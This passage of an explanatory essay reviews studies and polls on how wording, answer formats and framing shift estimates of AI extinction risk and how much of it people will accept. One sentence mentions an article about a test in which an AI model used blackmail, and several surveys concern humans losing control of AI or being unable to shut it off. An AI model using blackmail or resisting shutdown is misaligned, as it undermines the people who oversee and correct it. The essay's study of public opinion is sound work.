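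The question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks comes close to measuring acceptance, because people have to weigh one against the other to answer it, but it doesn't include a probability. A reader whose answer became less favorable may have decided that AI was more dangerous or less useful than she had thought, and her answer can't show which. She might still accept the same chance of a given harm in return for a given benefit.

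The researchers also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so those who remained in the article groups may have been more patient than the control group. This matters less for the 0.91-point gap between the two article groups.

The two articles differed in almost every sentence, so the experiment can't show whether particular words mattered. Critics often complain that describing AI as if it were human, with verbs such as "think" and "decide", exaggerates what it can do. To test the effect of such language, Hou and colleagues took articles about language models (the technology behind chatbots) and about recommendation systems, and wrote two versions of each. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

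Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans with no background in computing answered questions before and after reading three articles. Most read one of the edited versions. A separate group of 97 read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including an overview of catastrophic risks and an account of a test in which an AI model used blackmail.

Human-like language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame for AI's mistakes, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers. With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The researchers caution that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

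The articles about danger, by contrast, made people view AI's effect on society less positively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles.

Agreement with statements about losing control to AI fell after every set of articles, including the ones about danger, probably because the later statements were more extreme. One was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The average fell by only 0.14 points after the articles about danger, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the others. This difference suggests that the warnings kept concern higher than it would have been, although a before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that they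 had slightly reassured people.

A German experiment did find that wording had an effect, but on trust. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI* reports that 862 people trusted AI more after reading an article about its progress than after one about its risks, and that machine-like wording increased trust further. Human-like wording could therefore affect how much people trust AI without changing how dangerous they think it is. Neither experiment measured how much danger people would accept.

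### An hour with a live speaker

An audience at a talk hears a long argument and sees the person making it. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might better understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

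The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

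A six-point rise on a scale from 0 to 100 is about as large, relative to the scale, as the shift among the Zurich participants after they read five headlines. The questions and audiences were too different for a fair comparison between headlines and a live speaker. But the similarity is a reason not to assume that an hour-long lecture changes people's views far more than a few minutes of reading.

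The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with everyone's death in its title, and before it began they already put the risk about ten times as high as the median AI researcher had in 2023. It is hard to say which way this biased the result, because sympathetic listeners may be easy to persuade, but anyone who already put the risk at 95% could barely raise their estimate.

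Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Forty answered only the first, and if the talk had annoyed or bored most of them, the average shift would be too high.

Kestin and Soares could have created a comparison group by randomly choosing half the audience to answer before the event and half to answer afterwards, so that nobody had an earlier answer to remember or improve on. But those who answered afterwards would still have heard the argument from Soares in a room full of other people. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker, the researchers would have needed another randomly chosen group to read a transcript without his name.

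The event changed how likely people thought the outcome was, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. It also raised their confidence in their estimates from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares did not ask how much risk the audience would accept, so a listener whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may have found both levels of risk intolerable.

### How bad people think extinction is

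The Zurich participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, even though existential risks could end humanity and present harms include biased software. Some participants may have given everything a high score, but research on extinction in general suggests that people don't think of everything that would be lost when they hear the word.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. It is more revealing to ask which step is worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people. But survivors of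 the 80% catastrophe could rebuild, so anyone who cares most about humanity's future should consider the second step worse.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans to different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Britons who found the step to extinction worse | Americans who found the step to extinction worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
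| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that extinction ends humanity's future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages exclude people who didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order. With them included, the British figures are still 19% for the plain description, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the better future. In the American results, every version differed clearly from the plain one except the sterility version, where the difference could have been chance.

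Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the lost future unless prompted to consider it. People whose main cause is preventing extinction did not need the prompt. Of the 28 who saw the plain description and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought the step to extinction was worse. Someone who writes "human extinction" in a survey may therefore mean the loss of every future generation, while most respondents picture eight billion deaths.

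This experiment changed moral judgments, not perceived likelihood or acceptance, and it didn't mention AI. Even so, how bad people think a harm is should affect how much risk of it they will tolerate. If a reminder of the lost future made the respondent in the earlier model judge the loss to be twice as bad, her threshold would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, as it did when she halved the benefits.

Describing a wonderful future could also make her more tolerant of AI risk. If the survey implied that humanity needs AI to get there, she would also value AI's benefits more. If the loss and the benefits both doubled, her threshold would return to 5%. An AI company and a campaigner against it could therefore use the same description for opposite purposes.

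Coleman and colleagues came closest to measuring a tolerance threshold. In January 2023, they asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among a randomly chosen group who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Both groups were given the same description of extinction, so thinking about a smaller disaster first roughly halved the figure.

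The figure fell much less than it would have if people had considered only the number of deaths. Eight billion people are 8,000 times as many as one million, so someone who counted only deaths and set the figure at 20% for a city of one million would set it at 0.0025% for humanity.

Despite the lower figure, the two groups gave almost the same answers when they divided limited resources between extinction risks and everyday issues such as healthcare and homelessness. Participants may have made up a percentage when asked for one and then ignored it. The percentage is also not strictly a tolerance threshold, since a person can find a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable and still want the government to deal with hospitals first.

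In a separate experiment with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues taught half the participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its harm. The lesson took 10 to 15 minutes and included an example of a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for. It barely changed the probability at which participants thought extinction should become society's top priority, which was 20% with the lesson and 22% without it. But the median perceived likelihood of extinction was 5% among those who took the lesson, compared with 12% among those who didn't. If a survey had asked only about likelihood, the people who took the lesson would have seemed much less concerned, even though both groups wanted society to put extinction first at almost the same level of risk.

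## How the number and the answer format change the result

Coleman and colleagues' lesson on probability more than halved the median estimate of extinction risk, but changing how people give their answers has had a far larger effect. In the public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament, a new answer format lowered the median by a factor of 750,000.

Nearly all the research on number and answer formats measures how likely people think an event is, not whether they would accept the risk. It still matters for acceptance because researchers have to choose an answer format when they ask for the highest probability someone would tolerate, and a number format when they ask whether a stated risk is acceptable.

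### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them for the percentage chance of several catastrophes that the tournament's forecasters were also considering. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he wondered at first whether the forecasters had told him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

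The researchers then asked the same group again, this time listing about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Converted into expected deaths a year, the group's earlier answer would make AI 14,000 times as deadly as flying, while the new one would make it about one-fortieth as deadly.

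Karger thinks people often can't tell very small probabilities apart, so someone who says 2% may mean something closer to 1 in 300,000. Few things in daily life happen as rarely as once in a million, and examples give people a scale. He demonstrated this on his interviewer, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

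The examples may also have acted as anchors, numbers that shift people's answers towards them even when they are irrelevant. 80,000 Hours reports that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant "as low as your list goes", the 1 in 30 million figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of examples. But a percentage box also anchors answers, because it makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100.

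The institute changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, and asked people who had already answered once. Giving a separate group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, would show how much of the fall came from writing the answer as odds.

A shift this large could distort any comparison between the risk people expect and the risk they would accept. The hypothetical respondent who estimated a 1% chance of extinction from AI but would accept only one in a million seemed to face a risk ten thousand times her limit. The formats alone could have produced a gap of that size if a pollster had asked for her estimate as a percentage and her limit as "1 in X" after showing her a list of rare events.

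### "Not at all likely", or 15%

People can also seem to consider extinction from AI much more or less likely depending on whether a survey asks for words or a percentage. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities offered Americans a verbal scale and estimated that 66% considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, it asked for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, although the most common answer was about 1% and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

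About one American in six would call extinction "not at all likely" and also give it a chance of 15% or more, assuming both questions ranked people in the same order and nobody had changed their mind between them. Answers to an identically worded question about worry barely changed over those two months, so opinion probably hadn't moved much. In June, 68% still worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their daily lives.

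However, the time period in the question did change. A person can reasonably think extinction is not at all likely in the near future but fairly likely by 2100, so we can't tell from the 66% and the 15% how much of the difference came from replacing words with numbers.

Some people seem to use a large percentage to express a small worry. Karger describes an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. A poll that offered verbal options might have recorded her as unconcerned, while one that asked for a percentage would have put her at the national median.

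### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Even when everyone gives a percentage, how they enter it affects the result. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls by AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The polls covered about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts asked how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or be substantially disempowered. People answered by typing into a text box, moving a slider or pressing a button marked with a range. They then read one of eleven arguments and answered again.

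Before reading anything, people who answered with buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who used other formats. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal. Across all formats, the mean was 24% and the median was 11%. To average the button answers, AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean of each range, which turns 5–25% into about 11%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint for their Harvard audience, which would turn the same range into 15%. Pollsters who use buttons therefore influence the result both when they choose the ranges and when they convert them into numbers.

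The format also affected how persuasive the arguments seemed. People changed their answers most often with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and some of the changes were noise. As a control, AI Impacts presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as an argument that AI threatens humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates.

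In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. People read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, which was less than half of the respondents' own median. In the log-odds model, someone who starts at 11% and gives the experts equal weight ends up less worried, at about 7.5%, so the result doesn't show that experts fail to persuade people. An experiment on source effects could miss a source's influence if it only measured whether people became more alarmed.

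AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and says it did no careful error checking. The polls give good reason to test answer formats before using them, but they don't reliably measure how much each format matters.

### Four ways to ask an expert

AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, yet their answers also depend on the wording. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the source of the well-known 5% median, each researcher received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. Nearly all of them also answered a broader question, which asked for the probability of each of five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

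| What researchers judged | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

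Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked the general question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a standard deviation of 26 points for the loss-of-control answers. If answers to the general question were about as spread out, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

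The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest mean of the four, even though it covered a broader outcome and researchers had to assume that human-level AI would exist, both of which should have raised the estimates. For this question, researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they had to account for the good ones, whereas the other questions drew attention to a single disaster.

The effect on forecasts of AI progress was even larger. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The group asked about occupations may have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would really use the machines, although the question told them to consider only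 what was possible.

### Did the survey lead its respondents?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would one day exist, which not all researchers believe. He thought campaigners could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

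Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question deserved at least one survey. She defended the survey's methods more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation didn't mention risk, and half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Researchers who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

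Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it affects the "extremely bad" question, not the three extinction questions that produced most of the headlines. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because the estimates rose when the question specified something about how extinction would happen. A vague question may have kept the numbers down. Grace agrees that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction rather than disempowerment.

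Both sides could accept that the median is more stable than the mean. Across the four questions, the median was 5% three times and 10% once, while the highest mean was more than twice the lowest.

None of this shows what the same researchers would have answered in the "1 in X" format. Grace doubts that their 5% stands for a tiny probability. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also finds it hard to see why 5% would mean less than 1% when many colleagues gave 10% or 50%. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, and that the public's 750,000-fold shift has been observed only once.

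The college graduates' median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, which weakens her point about rounding. People who have thought a lot about AI may also have done so because they were already worried. Still, experts have more settled views than the public, so a new format should change their answers less. How much less is unknown, since Karger said in 2024 that his team had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters. If it lowered the researchers' 5% by a factor of only 750, a thousandth as much, their median would be about 1 in 15,000.

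A probability can also be reported as the answer to a question that the experts weren't asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each of several scenarios. It then presented the average predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected to this presentation. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% for the rapid scenario, because she expects 23% of the panel to choose it. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

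### Reading 1% and reading 1 in 100

When a survey states the risk instead of asking for it, people have to interpret the number. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a 5% chance less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "5 in 100", although all three are equal. Psychologists call the second difference ratio bias, which means that people pay too much attention to the number of victims and too little to the size of the group.

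This seems to conflict with the tournament's public survey, in which odds made the estimates smaller. The difference may be that respondents there had to produce the number themselves. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more frightening than 0.1%, a person who wants to express mild concern will need a larger X in "1 in X". The same bias can therefore make a risk seem bigger when people are told the number and lead them to give a smaller one when they estimate it. This bias alone is unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold change, so the examples probably caused much of it.

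Experiments with weather forecasts have produced less consistent results. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews a series in which forecasts used probabilities or frequencies, described the good or the bad outcome, and concerned a high or a low risk. These differences mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. In a 2009 experiment, Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood a probability better than a frequency, contrary to earlier research.

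For very small risks, frequencies avoid strings of decimals. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because the bigger number is the smaller risk. The annual risks of an AI catastrophe worked out earlier were about 1 in 13,500 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 1,900 on the specialists', and a reader could easily think the first is larger. They are easier to compare as 74 and 526 in a million. The paper also recommends giving a risk in more than one format, such as "a 5% chance, or five people in every hundred".

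"Five in every hundred" is an awkward way to describe the risk of extinction. For a medical treatment, it means that five of every hundred patients die. Extinction kills everyone or no one, so the hundred would have to be imaginary worlds, five of which end in extinction. A respondent who pictures five deaths among a hundred people has misunderstood the harm as well as the probability, and might accept a risk she would otherwise refuse.

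### One year, ten years or 75

The same danger can also seem small or large depending on the period. If the risk of a catastrophe is constant from year to year:

Chance of catastrophe within n years = 1 − (1 − annual risk)^n

An annual risk of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.999^10) and about 7% over 75 years (1 − 0.999^75). Suppose someone refuses any risk above 3% without considering the period it covers. They would accept 0.1% for next year and 1% for the next decade but refuse 7% by the end of the century, although all three figures describe the same danger.

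A question about his tolerance threshold would have the same problem. If he answered "1%" whatever period the pollster asked about, he would be accepting a risk of about 0.1% a year over the next decade, but only about 0.013% a year over the next 75 years. He would seem seven and a half times as cautious because the question covered a longer period.

No published experiment appears to have varied the time period in a question about acceptable AI risk. In the survey of AI researchers, which asked about likelihood instead, adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean estimate by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The researchers may have expected nearly all of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. In UC Merced's experiment, moving the date of job losses from 2060 to 2026 made no clear difference to worry either.

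Survey writers can't safely use the formula to convert a real forecast from one period to another. The tournament's superforecasters placed most of the risk late in the century, so spreading their 0.38% evenly over the years would make the chance of extinction by 2030 about 400 times as high as they forecast.

### What different wordings agree on

Some findings about public opinion hold even when the wording changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random and published their full questions. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI, whether the question was about excitement, harm or benefit to society.

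The size of the majority varied much more. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose. Another 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, a ratio of 1.6 to one. Someone could quote Pew to show that hardly anyone likes AI, or Quinnipiac to show that a third of the country does.

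Comparisons over time are safer when the question stays the same. In 2021, Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. The balance has since become much more negative, although Pew introduced the question slightly differently in 2021. From its spring 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Quinnipiac found the opposite three years later, but its wording and sample were also different.

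Roser left out polls of people who sign themselves up to online panels, because these can be very inaccurate on unusual opinions. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The tournament's public survey and Rethink Priorities' June poll both used Prolific, where people also sign themselves up. Rethink Priorities removed respondents who failed attention checks, which should help. But even a few people in a hundred typing a large number without thinking can noticeably raise the average estimate of a rare catastrophe, whatever answer format the researchers choose.

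## What the risk is weighed against

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives, so even an accurate, clearly presented percentage can't settle the question. A patient might agree to an operation with a 2% chance of death if she would otherwise die within a year, but refuse the same operation if an ointment would cure her. In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks. Each option has its own benefits and drawbacks, which people weigh along with the risk.

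The patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, whereas an AI company's shareholders could profit from a system whose failure kills people who never used it.

### Judging acceptable risk from behaviour or from answers

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what level of risk is acceptable from how people behave. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the benefits and dangers of its established technologies, and that accident and economic statistics would reveal it. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit by how much people spent on an activity or how much it added to their income.

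Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. If that held for AI, two analysts who agreed about the danger would set risk limits that differed by a factor of eight when one expected twice the benefit the other did.

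Starr's method relies on people's behaviour, which is harder to fake than an opinion. But it assumes that they knew the risks and had a real choice. Many smokers started before they had heard about lung cancer, and someone who lives beside a chemical plant may be unable to afford to move. Under this method, both would count as accepting the risk.

The method works even less well for AI catastrophe. People who stop using chatbots give up the benefits of chatbots but face almost exactly the same chance of extinction, so their decision to use one doesn't show how much of that risk they accept.

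Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits, then said how much safer each one would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

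Participants considered most of the current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. But they would accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, as Starr had claimed. They also tolerated more risk when people took it voluntarily, could control it or understood it well.

Asking people directly assumes that they know what they would accept and would stand by it. People can demand a safer car in a questionnaire without paying the thousands it may cost them at a dealership. Seventy-six civic-minded volunteers are also a poor sample of the public.

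Neither study shows that choice alone explains why people accept voluntary risks more readily than imposed ones. Skiing accidents usually kill one person at a time, whereas imposed risks more often threaten many people at once or involve technology that the victims don't understand. An AI catastrophe would combine all of these features, and people could find the risk unacceptable because of any one of them.

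### Risk and benefit in the German study

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) applied the 1978 rating method to AI. It compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be, which the researchers called its value. All scores run from −100 to 100.

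| Measure | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Average personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Difference in value if benefit is 10 points higher | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Difference in value if risk is 10 points higher | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Share of differences in value that risk and benefit account for | 82% | 55% |

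Perceived benefit had about twice as much weight as perceived risk in the public's evaluations, and about three times as much in the experts'. But the experts viewed AI more favourably because they saw more benefit and less risk, not because they weighted the two differently. If the public had perceived the same risks and benefits as the experts but kept its own weights, its average value score would have risen by 20 points to about zero, slightly above the experts' own score. About 14 of those points would have come from seeing more benefit and six from seeing less risk.

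This calculation treats the ratings as causes, which they may not be. Among the public, benefit and value scores were so closely correlated (0.87) that many people may have been expressing one general feeling about AI in two ways. Someone who dislikes AI may call it useless, risky and bad without weighing the risks against the benefits.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the public's answers, compared the average scores of the 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit accounted for 96.4% of the differences in value between statements, while perceived likelihood had no significant relationship with value. The value question told people to assume that the development had happened, which gave them little reason to consider its likelihood, so this result doesn't show whether people care how likely a harm is.

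The ratings are also a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk people would tolerate. On average, the public rated "destroys humanity" less negatively (−43.4) than AI supervising people's private lives (−50.6). It also rated the surveillance as the greater personal risk (67.1 versus 42.3). People thought surveillance was much more likely, which may have influenced their other ratings despite the instruction not to let it. Experts gave the destruction of humanity −80.8, though only about 25 of them would have seen that statement.

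### What conjoint experiments reveal

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages whose features vary at random, whereas rating scales let them call every benefit valuable and every risk unacceptable. The effect of a feature is the difference between how often people choose packages with it and how often they choose packages without it. Researchers can compare these effects to see which features people would give up to keep others.

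In *Public preferences for governing AI technology*, Ehret (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in five countries to find out when people want to restrict or ban AI systems. A system's economic consequences and ethical features both affected people's preferences, and the balance between the two varied considerably between countries.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

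People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of having governments write the rules instead of technology firms, or of making the rules international instead of national. The average respondent would therefore probably prefer a national safety rule written by technology firms to an international innovation rule written by governments, even though government authorship and international scope are each more popular.

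The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker in India. In China, it was too small to distinguish from chance. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, which suggests that it partly reflects how dangerous people believe AI is, not only how much they value safety.

People chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so its position mattered almost as much as whether it aimed for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order, so the effect didn't bias the result, but it suggests many choices were not firm. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

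Neither experiment varied the probability of catastrophe, so both measured policy preferences rather than acceptable risk. "Safety" and "innovation" had no amounts attached, so the 12 points show which one people prefer, but not how much innovation they would give up to reduce the risk from 2% to 1%. If the packages had included probabilities and specific benefits, the researchers could have calculated how much extra risk people would accept for a given benefit.

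### Trade-offs in the September 2026 polls

After the September warnings from Anthropic employees, pollsters also asked Americans to make trade-offs. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits, according to The Express Tribune. The same respondents were more evenly divided over whether to give up national advantage for safety. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the American lead.

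The cautious answer led by 17 points when weighed against AI's benefits and by six when weighed against falling behind other countries. The same people answered both questions, so the difference can't be due to the sample. But it may not be due to the alternative alone, because the cautious answer was a pause in one question and safer AI in the other.

The question about the American lead comes closer to measuring acceptance than most, but it didn't specify a probability. The 37% who would accept the risk may have had a tiny one in mind. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Since the two shares add up to 100%, everyone who accepted the risk may have considered it less than moderate.

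As in the Australian polls on regulation, a middle option can change the result. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down, which fits the CBS News result. Some of the 48% who supported a pause in the Politico poll might have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

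Support for caution is highest when its drawbacks are vague. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The question didn't specify how long the delay would be or what people would miss. The Australian survey specified a ten-year delay and still found 80% in favour, but it paired the delay with a large reduction in risk.

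Respondents can avoid trade-offs when a poll covers each goal in a separate question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. At least a quarter of respondents must have given high importance to both human control and competition with China, but the poll can't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

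Earlier polls compared caution with other alternatives. In May 2025, Axios asked people to weigh it against breakthroughs (*Americans to business*). That December, Fox News asked them to weigh it against foreign rivals (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop it quickly, even if that means mistakes | 77% to 23% |
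| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough | Continue because of the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Sputnik, September 2026 | Make AI safer, even if the US falls behind | Accept the risk to keep the US lead | 43% to 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

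Both polls mentioned rival countries, yet caution won by about 60 points in Fox News' poll and six in Politico's. Fox News' cautious option didn't say that the US would fall behind, so respondents could hope to be careful and still win, which Politico's wording ruled out. Americans may also have changed their minds in the nine months between the polls, and Fox News surveyed only registered voters. But it seems unlikely that Americans became so much less cautious in a year when public concern about AI stayed high.

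A single poll by a campaign group can produce support for different policies. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three-quarters of Americans backed slow, regulated development and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. More than a third must have supported both, although a pause would rule out even slow development.

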